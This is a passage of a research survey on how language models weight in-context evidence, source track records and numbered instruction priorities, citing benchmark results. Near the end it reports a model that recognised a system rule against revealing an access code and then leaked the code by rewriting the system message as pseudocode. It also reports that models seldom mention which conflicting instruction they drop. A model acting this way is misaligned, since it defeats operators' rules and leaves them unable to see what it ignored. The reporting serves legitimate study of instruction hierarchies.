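Monea and colleagues found that true feedback had a substantial effect, while Kwon and colleagues found a small one. One possible reason is that the tasks differ in how well a model can judge the examples without feedback. A model can often predict from a program's text whether it is likely to work, so the reward adds little. Predicting which of 77 unfamiliar categories a bank uses for a question is harder, so the feedback adds more information. If this explanation is right, scores should matter most when the model can't judge an example's quality from the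 example alone.

Model size may also matter. Kwon and colleagues did not test models with more than 100 billion parameters, and they note that other prompts or models might respond more strongly to rewards. It would be useful to repeat Song and colleagues' experiments with shuffled rewards on a leading model of 2026.

### Weighting examples inside the model

A different approach is to weight the examples without writing scores in the prompt. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Demonstration Examples are Equally Beneficial*, search for a good weight for each demonstration and apply it in the attention calculation. (This is a different group from the one that developed the optimisation loop.)

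To compare sets of weights without additional labelled data, the researchers test how well the demonstrations predict each other. They hide the label of one demonstration, have the model predict it from the rest of the prompt, and repeat this for each of the k demonstrations. The score for a set of weights w is the average log-probability of the correct labels:

S(w) = (1/k) Σ log P(yᵢ | prompt with yᵢ hidden, w).

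Each weight can take one of three values, such as 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, so eight demonstrations have 3⁸ = 6,561 possible combinations. The method chooses the best value for the first demonstration, then for the second and so on, which requires only 24 tests instead of 6,561.

The researchers apply the weights in two ways. The first scales a demonstration's share of attention by its weight, much as CrAM does for documents. The second multiplies the demonstration's keys by the weight, which scales its matches before the softmax. A weight of 1.1 turns a match of 4 into 4.4, making its exponential about 1.5 times as large, but it turns a match of −4 into −4.4, making its exponential smaller. With the second method, a higher weight therefore strengthens the existing pattern of attention and doesn't always give the demonstration more influence.

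They tested five models with 355 million to 13 billion parameters on eight text classification tasks, including sentiment and news topics. The table shows average accuracy across the tasks with 16 demonstrations. Each result is an average over 100 random sets of demonstrations.

| Parameters | Equal weights | Weighted shares | Weighted keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 355 million | 57.3% | 63.7% | 65.8% |
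| 1.3 billion | 61.0% | 65.4% | 68.6% |
| 2.7 billion | 65.3% | 70.9% | 73.7% |
| 6.7 billion | 67.5% | 68.9% | 72.5% |
| 13 billion | 73.0% | 74.7% | 77.3% |

Weighting the keys improved the average by 4 to 9 points, but the gains varied widely between tasks. In the largest model, accuracy at telling subjective from objective sentences rose from 61.9 to 77.2 percent, while accuracy on a dataset of encyclopaedia topics fell from 89.3 to 89.2 percent. With fewer than four demonstrations, the method made little difference.

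Like CrAM, the method doesn't depend on the model interpreting a score, but it requires access to the model's internals, which companies usually don't provide for their best models.

The best weights did not simply reflect how good each demonstration was. When the researchers classified film reviews using one demonstration at a time, average accuracy was 58.3 percent with demonstrations weighted 1.1, 65.2 percent with those weighted 1.0, and 61.4 percent with those weighted 0.9. The search had given the highest weight to the demonstrations that were least useful on their own. Demonstrations at the beginning of the prompt also tended to get higher weights than those in the middle. The best weight for a demonstration seems to depend on its position and on the other demonstrations, which a person rating its quality in isolation would not consider.

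## Can a model learn how far to trust a source from examples of its record?

A prompt can convey how reliable a source is by listing cases in which it was right or wrong, instead of giving it a score. The model then has to work out how much to trust the source.

Suppose one source has answered 18 of 20 yes/no questions correctly and another 10 of 20. A reasoner who initially considers every level of reliability equally likely can use the coin-toss formula (k + 1)/(n + 2), with correct answers in place of heads. The probability that the next answer is right is 19/22, or 86 percent, for the first source and 50 percent for the second. Their log-odds weights are 1.85 and 0. A source that has been right five times out of five gets nearly the same weight as the first, 1.79, but based on much less evidence. One mistake would lower its weight to 1.10, while the first source's weight would drop only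 to 1.56.

A source's record doesn't show how to combine answers from several sources, so, like a list of scored attempts, it doesn't demonstrate a weighting rule. The model gets the idea that accurate sources deserve more trust from its training or the instructions. The experiments below test whether a model can infer a source's reliability from examples and then use it.

### Grading the advisers

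In *Epistemic Context Learning*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) study models that receive advice from other models, called peers. The prompt shows five earlier questions with each peer's answers, then a new question with the peers' answers to it. The prompt omits the correct answers to the earlier questions, so the model has to grade the peers itself. In one example, four peers name the first day of spring in the United States, and only one, called George, answers 21 March. A model that can produce the correct date itself can give George credit.

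With everything in a single prompt, small models made little use of the record. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train Qwen 2.5-3B and Llama 3.2-3B to answer correctly when one peer was always right and the other always wrong. They then swapped the two peers' roles on the final question only. A model that relied on the record would follow the wrong peer, and its accuracy would fall sharply. Accuracy changed by between −11 and +8 points. It fell by 30 to 68 points when both peers gave wrong answers, so the models did depend heavily on the peers' current answers.

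Zhou and colleagues therefore split the task into two steps:

1. The model sees only the history. In one version it summarises each peer's record, and in another it names the most trustworthy peer.
2. The model sees what it wrote in the first step, the new question and the peers' answers to it, but no longer the history.

The instructions tell the model to look at accuracy in the first step, but they don't tell it to follow the accurate peer in the second.

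### What prompting achieves and what training adds

The results for Qwen 2.5-3B on programming questions, with two peers who gave answers but no reasoning, separate the two contributions.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One prompt, no further training | 50.0% |
| One prompt, reinforcement learning | 75.7% |
| Two steps, no further training | 75.7% |
| Two steps, reinforcement learning on the final answer | 77.0% |
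| Two steps, with an added reward for naming the reliable peer | 89.2% |

Splitting the prompt helped as much as reinforcement learning did with a single prompt. With the split prompt, training on final answers added only about one point, and rewarding the model for naming the right peer added another 12. With a single prompt, that same reward lowered accuracy to 55.4 percent. The researchers attribute the drop to the model using the current answers to guess which peer was reliable.

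A harder test used four peers, one always right and three always wrong, on 90 questions from MMLU-Pro and 40 from GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. The table compares models that saw only the peers' current answers with models that first used the peers' history to name the most trustworthy one.

| Model | MMLU-Pro, no history | MMLU-Pro, history | GPQA, no history | GPQA, history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
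| Qwen 3-4B, prompting only | 73.3% | 84.4% | 65.0% | 62.5% |
| Qwen 3-4B, reinforcement learning | 70.0% | 82.2% | 47.5% | 67.5% |
| Qwen 3-8B, prompting only | 60.0% | 70.0% | 42.5% | 35.0% |
| Qwen 3-8B, reinforcement learning | 71.1% | 83.3% | 45.0% | 50.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, prompting only | 83.3% | 87.8% | 77.5% | 82.5% |
| GPT-5-mini, prompting only | 84.4% | 87.8% | 87.5% | 85.0% |
| GPT-5.2, prompting only | 85.6% | 88.9% | 92.5% | 97.5% |
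| Gemini 3 Flash, prompting only | 84.4% | 97.8% | 87.5% | 97.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, prompting only | 91.1% | 96.7% | 90.0% | 100.0% |

A model that always identified and followed the reliable peer would score 100 percent. The Gemini models came close to that with prompting alone, so they didn't need gradient updates to learn from the record.

Training improved the small models' use of the history less than it first appears. Qwen 3-8B's accuracy on MMLU-Pro with the history rose from 70.0 to 83.3 percent after training, but its accuracy without the history rose almost as much, so the benefit of the history grew only from 10 to 12 points. On GPQA, the trained Qwen 3-4B scored 20 points higher with the history than without it, mainly because training had lowered its accuracy without the history. With the history, it answered only two more of the 40 questions correctly than the untrained model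 did.

GPQA was harder for the small models partly because they couldn't grade the peers' past answers. Even after training, Qwen 3-4B named the reliable peer 97 percent of the time on MMLU-Pro but only 53 percent on GPQA, where guessing would give 25 percent. DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash named the reliable peer 85 to 93 percent of the time on GPQA. This limits the method, because a model needs advice most on subjects it knows little about, where it can't tell which past answers were right. Adding the correct answers to the history would show how much of the difficulty comes from grading.

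The researchers also repeated the test in which the trusted peer is suddenly wrong and a distrusted one is right. Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy on GPQA fell from 97.5 to 35.0 percent, so the record influenced its answers. GPT-5-mini's accuracy fell only from 85.0 to 75.0 percent, although it had named the reliable peer about as often as Gemini had. It apparently gave more weight to its own knowledge.

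When peers are always right or always wrong, a model only has to find the best peer and copy it. The gains were smaller when the peers were four ordinary models of different strength. GPT-5-mini rose from 82.2 to 85.6 percent on MMLU-Pro, but Gemini 3 Pro fell from 87.8 to 85.6. Neither test measures whether a model gives the appropriate weight to a peer that was right four times out of five.

### How far a record reaches

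Guan's experiment with two river forecasters removes the grading problem, because the prompt lists each forecast alongside what the river did. One forecaster was right in 18 of 20 weeks and the other in 10. When asked which they would consult, all six models picked the better forecaster at least 96 percent of the time.

The models then rated from 0 to 100 how likely various claims were to be true. The table shows how much higher the rating was when the better forecaster made the claim than when the other man did.

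| Model | New river forecasts | Other facts about the river | Natural causes | Spiritual causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8 | 25.1 | 24.5 | 0.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.8 | 24.8 | 22.7 | −0.1 |
| GPT-5 | 19.3 | 12.8 | 20.2 | 3.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29.2 | 18.8 | 30.3 | 5.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 41.1 | 23.1 | 18.2 | 1.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 15.5 | −1.4 | 3.3 | 0.0 |

For a new forecast that otherwise had a 50% chance of being true, the formula above gives a difference of 36 points (86 minus 50). Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3.5-27B came close to this difference, while GPT-5 and Llama-3.3-70B showed only about half of it.

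The last two columns concern a forecaster's explanations of events in the village, such as that a summer fever starts in the goat pens, or that the spirits of the burial ground send it. Five models extended the trust he had earned through his forecasts to natural explanations, but hardly to spiritual ones. Llama-3.3-70B didn't extend it to either. Its narrow use of the record is as defensible as the other models' broader use, because skill at predicting water levels may be little evidence that a man understands fevers.

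Perhaps the figures are low because the models gave spiritual causes almost no chance from the start. They rated these claims between 0 and 7 when nobody endorsed them. But a low starting point doesn't by itself make a record useless. If the better forecaster's record applied fully, his endorsement would multiply the odds of a claim by 19/3, which raises a probability of 5 percent to 25 percent.

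To test this explanation, Guan told the models that they had lived all their lives in a village where everyone knows that spirits exist. Spiritual claims then started at 26 to 63 points. In Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, the better forecaster's word still added only 5 to 9 points, compared with 25 to 27 for natural causes. The gap disappeared in Qwen3.5-27B, so the low starting point may have caused it in that model. Most of these results rest on one response per prompt, and the models may have been playing the part of a villager.

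The forecaster's account of his method also mattered. When he said that a river spirit showed him the water levels, rather than that he read them off a marked post, the advantage of his word on natural causes shrank by 5 to 18 points in every model, even though the twenty weeks of results were the same.

Models can also neglect a source's record in favour of other information in the prompt. Zhang and colleagues swapped two observers' histories and also varied whether the evidence behind their reports was independent. Swapping the histories shifted GPT-6 Sol's choices by 100 points, while varying independence shifted them by less than 1. GPT-5.4 showed the opposite pattern, with a shift of 6 points for histories and 70 for independence. An ideal reasoner should consider both. In two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters, just restating the facts increased the influence of the histories, which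 is consistent with the benefit of having a model summarise a record before using it.

### Content and weight

None of these experiments measures how much evidence a model treats a record as containing. Li and colleagues (the coin-toss group, not the gated-attention one) measure this by separating a prediction's content, which is what it predicts, such as a 50 percent chance of heads, from its weight, which is the number of new observations it is worth. Weight is much like the effective sample size of a description.

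Suppose a model sees n tosses of which a share π are heads, and then m new tosses of which a share κ are heads. An ideal reasoner predicts heads on the next toss with probability

(nπ + mκ + 1)/(n + m + 2).

Let a be the amount by which the prediction changes per unit of π, and S the amount by which it changes per unit of κ. For the ideal reasoner, a = n/(n + m + 2) and S = m/(n + m + 2), so a/S = n/m. The weight

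w = m × a/S

is therefore n, the true number of old tosses.

With 64 old tosses and 16 new ones, a is 64/82 = 0.78 and S is 16/82 = 0.195, so w = 16 × 0.78/0.195 = 64. If a model's prediction had a = 0.55 and S = 0.35, w would be about 25, so the model would be treating the 64 old tosses as if there were only 25. Using the ratio also keeps general caution from affecting w. If a model always answers halfway between the right prediction and 50 percent, a and S are both halved and w stays the same.

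### The same tosses, listed or summarised

Li and colleagues gave nine open models the past tosses either as a list in their original order or as a sentence with the totals, such as 32 heads and 32 tails in 64 observations. They then asked for the expected number of heads in the next hundred tosses or the probability that the next toss would be heads. An ideal reasoner would give 64 tosses the weight of 64 observations regardless of how the evidence was presented or the question was worded.

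| Model | Expected number: list | Expected number: summary | Next toss: list | Next toss: summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25 | 65 | 21 | 22 |
| Qwen3-8B | 40 | 56 | 32 | 13 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 46 | 52 | 21 | 13 |
| Gemma-3-27B | no usable answers | no usable answers | 24 | 13 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38 | 151 | 28 | 107 |
| Qwen3-32B | 24 | 128 | 53 | 42 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 28 | 37 | 23 | 21 |
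| Qwen3-235B | 34 | 100 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20 | 9 | 27 | 25 |

Lists were worth between 20 and 53 tosses, always less than the correct 64. Summaries were worth between 9 and 151. Larger models came no closer to 64 on average, though the three largest gave the list and the summary similar weights when asked about the next toss. No fixed correction would work, because the errors have no consistent direction. Qwen3-32B gave the summary five times the weight of the list under one question and slightly less weight than the list under the other.

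A model's current estimate doesn't show how far new tosses will move it. The researchers picked lists and summaries that led to estimates within two points of each other, then added the same 16 tosses to each. In four of the six smaller models in the table, the estimate moved 1.6 to 2.2 times as far after a summary as after a list. In Qwen3.8-27B, it moved 2.5 times as far after a list as after a summary. Only in Qwen3-32B did it move about as far after either.

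The layout of the prompt affected how much weight the models gave to new tosses. S measures how strongly a model's next-token probabilities responded to 16 new tosses after a list of 64, and its ideal value is about 0.2. When the new tosses were on a separate line with their own heading, S was 0.76 in Qwen3.8-27B, 0.71 in Qwen3-8B and 0.36 in Llama-3.1-8B. When they continued the old line, S was 0.18, 0.08 and 0.00, respectively. If a prompt adds a source's latest results to its record, the layout could therefore lead a model to give those results too much weight or almost none.

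### Examples against a stated rate

An earlier study of coin flips, *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025), had more favourable results. It measured the probability that small open models give to "heads" as the next word. Every model started with a bias towards heads. Telling the models how often the coin landed on heads had little effect on those without instruction tuning, which still gave heads a probability of about 60 to 80 percent. Example flips worked better. Three were enough to improve the predictions noticeably, although even a hundred did not remove the error completely.

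Li and colleagues found one reason why the examples were more effective than the statement. When the share of heads in a list of 64 tosses rose by 10 points, the probability that Llama-3.1-8B gave to heads as the next token rose by 7.4 points, but its answer to the question about the next hundred tosses rose by only 0.2. When a stated rate rose by the same amount, the next-token probability rose by only 0.1 points and the answer by 9.9. Whether a record or a stated figure seems to have more influence can therefore depend on which output the experimenter measures. The contrast was weaker in larger models, whose answers also followed the list.

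Gupta and colleagues conclude that the models update roughly as Bayes' rule requires and that most errors come from their starting bias. But their results also suggest that the models give long records too little weight. They gave the models 100 flips of a coin that favoured heads in the first half and tails in the second. The predictions fitted best on the assumption that the models discounted older flips, multiplying the counts so far by a factor γ slightly below 1 before adding each new flip. Discounting limits how much weight a record can have, however long it is. If γ were 0.95, for example, 64 flips would count as about 19, and no record could count as more than 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20. This resembles what Li and colleagues found in Llama-3.1-8B's next-token probabilities, where a list of 64 tosses counted as 17 and the weight hardly grew after the first 32.

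Discounting older results wastes evidence if a coin never changes, but it may be sensible for a source, since a news outlet or a piece of software can become better or worse over time.

The tests of stated rates also included a source that had been accurate either 95 or 55 percent of the time. An ideal reasoner would discount the less accurate source's report from the start and abandon it sooner when the tosses contradicted it. Of the six models tested, only Qwen3-32B did both. After 16 new tosses, the more accurate source's report kept 83 percent of its influence on the model's estimate, while the less accurate source's report kept 45 percent.

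### Why the amount of evidence gets lost

Li and colleagues propose that a model attends to the text again each time it answers, rather than keeping a running count of the evidence, and that the weight it gives the evidence depends on what it retrieves. On this account, a model can easily copy the proportion of heads from a summary, but the total number of tosses affects its answer only if it calculates with that number.

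Several interventions support this account. In Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers blocked attention from later text to the first 48 tosses in a list of 64. The influence of those old tosses on the current prediction fell to about a third, and their weight fell in nearly the same proportion, from 14 tosses to 4. The network had still processed the last 16 tosses with access to the first 48, so if it had stored a count at those positions, the weight should have survived.

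In another test, the researchers added a vector to the model's internal calculations that made it predict as if it had seen more heads or more tails, without any evidence for this in the text. Sixteen new tosses removed most of this effect in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, whereas an unrelated passage about a library left it intact. The account is less certain for other architectures. In Qwen3.8-27B, where most layers carry a running state forward instead of using ordinary attention, the vector's effect lasted through new tosses at least as well as the effect of a real record did.

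### Counting before answering

If a model fails to account for the number of observations because it doesn't calculate with it, writing the numbers down should help. Li and colleagues tested this by letting Qwen3-32B, Qwen3.8-27B and Qwen3.5-122B reason before answering. Without reasoning, 64 tosses had counted as 17 to 30 tosses when given as a list and 16 to 107 when given as a summary. With reasoning, they counted as 58 to 67 in both forms. When new tosses followed a list or summary of 64, the models wrote down the old and new counts, added them and calculated the answer from the total in at least 94 percent of cases.

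The answer then depends on the written count, even when it is wrong. In one case, Qwen3-32B counted 26 heads in a list that contained 27 and answered 41 percent instead of 42. Among Qwen3.8-27B's answers where a miscount made a difference, 179 of 183 matched the wrong count. Across the three models, 64 to 79 percent of answers after a list of 64 tosses were exactly right, compared with 94 to 99 percent after a summary. Answers after a list also used a median of about 1,900 to 11,100 tokens, more than twice as many as answers after a summary.

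Some leading models of late 2026 do well on this task with little or no written reasoning. With reasoning switched off, Gemini 4 Argon gave 64 tosses a weight of 58 to 64 whether they were listed or summarized, though it still reasoned on 5 percent of prompts. GPT-6 Sol gave them a weight of 67 to 72 when they were listed but only 39 to 49 when they were summarized. Claude Opus 5.5, whose reasoning can't be switched off, gave them a weight of 66 in both forms. These models may still calculate internally before they reply, which an outside experimenter can't see.

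None of these studies measured the weight of a source's record in the same way, but the effects of overcounting or undercounting it are easy to calculate. Suppose a source was right in 58 of 64 cases and then in only 8 of the next 16. An ideal reasoner would estimate its reliability at 82 percent, a log-odds weight of 1.50. A model that counted the first 64 cases as 24 would estimate 73 percent, a weight of 1.00, and one that counted them as 128 would estimate 86 percent, a weight of 1.78. All three would have rated the source nearly the same before the 16 new cases. A prompt that gives the totals and asks the model to add them up before answering should avoid most of this error.

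Counting is not enough with real sources, however, because the model must also know which past answers were right and decide which are relevant to the new question. *BaRe-Mem* (2026) moves this work out of the prompt. It keeps a statistical memory alongside a model with fixed parameters, starts every adviser at a reliability of one half, and revises that estimate whenever someone verifies an answer. The estimates depend on how similar the new question is to earlier ones, so an adviser can earn trust on one subject without earning it on every subject.

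## Do priority numbers on instructions decide which constraint a model obeys?

A software agent can receive conflicting instructions from the company that runs it, the user, a configuration file and the output of a tool. Its developer can attach a number to each instruction to show the model which ones matter more. The number can be a priority, where only the ranking decides which instruction wins, or a weight, where the size of the number affects how far the model trades one constraint against another.

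The better recent models usually follow priority numbers when a prompt contains a single conflict and they reason before answering. They make many more mistakes when a prompt has a dozen numbered instructions, and they follow stated weights less reliably than priority numbers. The main tests of priority numbers give the rule in words, so they don't test whether models can learn it from examples.

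### When priority and weight disagree

Goel, Alimohammadi and Daw (2026), in *ASTOR*, define both ideas formally. Let vᵢ measure how far an output violates constraint i, with zero for an output that satisfies it. Under a weighted rule, the best output has the smallest total

Σ wᵢvᵢ,

where wᵢ is the weight of constraint i. Under a priority rule, the best output is the one that violates the top constraint least, and lower constraints only decide between outputs that tie on everything above them. Mathematicians call this order lexicographic, because it works like a dictionary, where the second letter matters only if the first letters match.

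Suppose a user wants a summary of at most 100 words that mentions five sales figures, and the length limit matters more. Draft A has 104 words and all five figures. Draft B has 98 words and only one figure. If the length limit always comes first, B is better, however many figures it leaves out. If instead a draft loses 1 point for each extra word and 3 for each missing figure, A loses 4 points and B loses 12, so A is better.

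A large enough weight has the same effect as a priority. In this example, a draft within the limit can lose at most 15 points for missing figures. If the penalty for each extra word were more than 15 points, every draft within the limit would outscore every draft above it. *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) proves a general version of this for instructions that an output either satisfies or violates.

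With twelve priority levels and one instruction at each, weights that double from 1 to 2,048 would make each instruction outweigh all the lower ones combined. Priority tags don't normally grow this fast. If a model treated tags of 82, 61 and 40 as weights, the two lower instructions would together outweigh the highest one.

### What models drop when nothing has priority

Models favor some constraints over others even without priority numbers. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) tested models on sets of constraints that no answer could satisfy together, without stating priorities. When many constraints competed, models mostly kept those that required no tracking as they wrote and dropped those that required an exact count. Across all the impossible prompts, models kept the easiest constraint 93 percent of the time and several of the counting constraints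 1 to 3 percent of the time. When two constraints contradicted each other directly, models tended to keep the one that required more planning.

When the harder constraint has the higher priority, a model therefore has to go against these preferences to follow the priority numbers. A fair test has to assign the numbers at random, so that a model can't succeed by following its preferences.

### Twelve numbered instructions at once

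Zhang and colleagues did this in ManyIH-Bench, a benchmark of 853 tasks. (This is the group that designed the two formats for priority numbers, not the one that swapped two observers' histories.)

In 427 of the tasks, the model solves a short Python problem and must follow twelve style instructions, each with its own priority number. In one task, including the MIT licence has priority 1, including the Apache licence has priority 2 and including no licence has priority 10, so the code must include the MIT licence. Lower-priority instructions still apply if they are compatible with the higher ones. The same task asks for variable names of at least three characters (priority 3), at least five characters (priority 5) and exactly one character (priority 8). The model should use names of at least five characters, which satisfies the first two requests. On average, 9.8 pairs of instructions conflict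 in each coding task, and six instructions remain in force.

The other 426 tasks use prompts from 46 real agents. Claude models wrote the conflicts, which span up to seven priority levels. In one task, a therapy chatbot's prompt contains instructions to share relatable breakup experiences (priority 3), to share only experiences of workplace conflict (priority 2) and never to share personal experiences (priority 1).

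A model passes a task only if it follows every instruction in force and its code passes all the tests for the Python problem. The table shows the percentage of tasks each model passed.

| Model | All tasks, lowest number wins | All tasks, highest number wins | Coding tasks, lowest number wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42.7 | 46.8 | 59.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 39.4 | 34.1 | 60.9 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 34.1 | 33.3 | 41.0 |
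| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.2 | 28.8 | 51.3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 32.7 | 32.7 | 42.4 |
| Grok 4.20 | 31.7 | 30.4 | 54.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.3 | 26.6 | 39.1 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 14.7 | 22.5 | 19.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 6.6 | 6.3 | 8.4 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 4.1 | 3.4 | 3.5 |

These models date from early 2026 or before. Zhang and colleagues later ran three newer ones on the coding tasks, and none beat GPT-5.4. GPT-5.5 passed 53.9 percent, GPT-5.6 Sol 52.5 percent and Claude Opus 5 50.4 percent. Opus 5 wrote working code more often than GPT-5.4 (93.4 against 89.7 percent) but followed all the style instructions less often (54.1 against 67.9 percent). GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 had to use a more random sampling setting, which may have lowered their scores.

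Counting a task as passed only if the model follows every instruction in force makes the models look worse at using priorities than they are. GPT-5.4 followed all six instructions in force 67.9 percent of the time. If its errors were independent, it followed each one about 94 percent of the time. The agent tasks have an average of 12.8 instructions in force, so under the same assumption, a model that followed each one 90 percent of the time would pass only about 26 percent of the tasks.

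Some failures may also come from faulty grading. A human reviewer looked at 100 of the automatic checks for the agent tasks and judged 81 faithful to their instruction, 11 unclear and 8 wrong. Zhang and colleagues infer that a score of about 80 percent is possible. The highest achievable score may be lower, because a task can include several of these checks.

### More levels and more reasoning

Zhang and colleagues made three versions of the coding tasks to see how the number of priority levels affects accuracy. One has six instructions at six levels and no conflicts, another has eight instructions and about four conflicts, and the third is the normal version with twelve instructions. All three have six instructions in force, so the model always has to satisfy the same number.

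Every model did worse on the normal version than on the version without conflicts. The drop ranged from 6.8 points for Qwen3.5-9B to 24.1 points for Sonnet 4.6. The numbers of levels, instructions and conflicts rose together, so the experiment doesn't show which of them caused the drop.

GPT-5.4 passed 15.5 percent of the coding tasks without reasoning and 60.9 percent with high reasoning effort. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did worse with low reasoning effort than with none, then recovered at higher settings. Without a separate reasoning step, both Claude models worked through each conflict in the visible reply before writing the code, but they stopped doing this with low effort. These results agree with the earlier numerical experiments, where models used a stated precision much better when they wrote out the calculation.

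Longer reasoning wasn't always better. GPT-5.4, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 typically used about 1,000 reasoning tokens. Qwen3.5-397B used about 7,000, often to recheck every instruction without changing its answer. It passed only 41.0 percent of the coding tasks.

### The same order with different numbers

Neither the format of priority tags nor their exact values should matter. On the coding tasks, changing the rule from "lowest number wins" to "highest number wins" lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy by 8.4 points and Opus 4.6's by 8.0, but raised Sonnet 4.6's by 2.3 and Qwen3.5-122B's by 5.9. Qwen3.5-122B gained only because more of its code worked, and it followed the style instructions slightly less often.

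We can't tell whether the direction of the scale caused the change, because the two formats also differ in their tags and numbers. One uses tags such as "Privilege 4" with numbers from 1 to 12, and the other uses tags such as "z=73" with more widely spaced numbers.

When Zhang and colleagues shifted the priority numbers slightly and kept their order, average accuracy changed by less than 5 points, but a larger share of individual results changed. GPT-5.4's result flipped between pass and fail on 16.4 percent of the tasks. Its accuracy rose by 4.7 points, so about 10.5 percent of tasks went from fail to pass and about 6 percent from pass to fail. The flip rate was 8.0 percent for Opus 4.6, 12.6 percent for Sonnet 4.6 and 17.1 percent for Qwen3.5-122B.

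Some of these flips would probably have occurred without any change in the numbers, because models can give different answers to the same prompt even at the least random setting. An experimenter would have to run the unchanged prompts twice to separate this noise from sensitivity to the numbers.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) included this control in a related experiment in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* They asked seven models to rate texts on a scale that explains each number in words, then reversed the scale so that 1 meant "excellent" instead of 5. On a set of news summaries, Gemma-4-31B gave the same rating 97.7 percent of the time when they repeated the original prompt, but an equivalent rating only 80.8 percent of the time when they reversed the scale. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 86.2 and 81.9 percent, so most of its disagreement under the reversed scale was noise. In 30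 of 35 combinations of model and dataset, reversing the scale reduced agreement by more than 2 points beyond the noise.

Explaining the scale therefore doesn't completely remove the influence of a number's usual meaning. In a prompt where priority 1 is the highest, this could make a model follow the instruction with the larger number slightly too often.

### One conflict at a time

Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, tested simpler conflicts on 14 open models with 0.6 to 122 billion parameters. Each of their 1,080 scenarios has up to five instructions that conflict on one detail, such as which file to write or how to capitalise a field name. A program checks which instruction the model followed.

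In one experiment, the researchers gave each instruction a priority from 1 to 6 and stated that the lower number takes precedence. The table shows how often some of the models followed this rule, excluding replies that followed none of the instructions.

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 51.3% | 52.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 63.3% | 74.3% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 65.8% | 87.5% |
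| Qwen3.5-9B | 72.5% | 91.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 93.9% | 98.5% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 75.7% | 95.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | not run | 94.3% |

The larger models clearly use the numbers, and reasoning helps them. But if replies that followed no instruction count as failures, the best result in the table drops from 98.5 to 87.1 percent. Laddha and colleagues conclude that, by this standard, none of the models would follow even two priority levels 95 percent of the time.

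Qwen3.5-9B followed the priority rule 91.2 percent of the time in Laddha and colleagues' scenarios, but it followed all the style instructions in only 13.3 percent of ManyIH-Bench's coding tasks. If it had followed each of the six instructions in force 91.2 percent of the time, independently, it would have followed all six in 58 percent of the tasks, so strict scoring alone can't explain the gap. Handling many instructions together probably makes each one harder to follow, although some of the style instructions may also be harder to carry out than the choices in the scenarios.

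### Position, role and label

Most prompts have no priority numbers. Developers rely on chat roles, which separate the operator's system message, the user's messages and tool output. Many models learn in training to rank system messages above user messages and user messages above tool output. A system message also normally comes first and reads like a policy, so an ordinary test can't show whether a model is responding to its role, position or wording. Laddha and colleagues kept each instruction's wording the same and varied its position, role and label separately.

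Position strongly affected which instruction models followed. When two conflicting instructions were in the same message, models followed the first one in 72 to 95 percent of the replies that followed either. When the instructions were in separate messages, this fell to between 23 and 63 percent. ManyIH-Bench puts its conflicting instructions in the same message, so the random order of its priorities is an important safeguard against this effect.

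Models followed instructions in the system message less often than the system role's rank suggests. When the researchers put the operator's instruction in the system message and a conflicting instruction later, Qwen 3 models followed the operator in only 6 to 17 percent of cases, and Qwen 3.5 models in 12 to 42 percent. The two gpt-oss models followed the operator in 63 and 76 percent, which fits their training to rank the operator's message above the user's.

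When the task was to call a tool or write a file, every model followed the operator's instruction more often, by 6 to 49 points, if the instruction was in a user message labelled as operator policy instead of the system message. This may be because the chat formats list the available tools in the system message, next to the operator's instruction. The effect disappeared in formatting tasks, which had no tools.

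Replies that break the intended order rarely mention it. When two instructions conflicted, at most 2.9 percent of the replies that followed one of them mentioned the conflict or expressed doubt. A developer has to check the output to find out which instruction the model dropped.

### Where the process breaks down

When a model follows the wrong instruction, it may have overlooked the right one, ranked the two incorrectly, or ranked them correctly but failed to act on that ranking. In *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, Kariyappa and Suh (2026) used written reasoning to distinguish these failures. They studied conflicts between system and user messages without priority numbers, and inserted up to eight harmless exchanges between the conflicting instructions.

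Failures generally became more common as the distance between the instructions grew. With no exchanges between them, Qwen3.6-35B mostly ranked the instructions incorrectly. At longer distances, it increasingly overlooked the system instruction on tasks about the form of the answer. On safety tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 mostly failed by reaching the right decision in its reasoning but breaking the rule in its answer. In one example, a system message prohibited revealing an access code. The model noted this in its reasoning, then revealed the code while rewriting the system message as pseudocode.

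Models could often recognise a violation that they had failed to avoid. In another test, the system message required English and the user's last message asked for French. Gemma-4-31B obeyed the system message 61.7 percent of the time when one exchange separated the two messages, and never when eight did. When asked separately whether the instructions conflicted, or whether an answer broke the rule, it was almost always right. This resembles how some models identified the more reliable observer but didn't follow that observer's report.

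A second check can therefore help. Kariyappa and Suh had models either look for conflicts in the prompt or review and correct a draft answer. For the three models they tested, the better check removed 81 to 99 percent of violations in tasks about the form of the answer. A developer who uses priority numbers could likewise ask the model to compare its draft with the highest-priority instructions.

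### Training a five-level hierarchy

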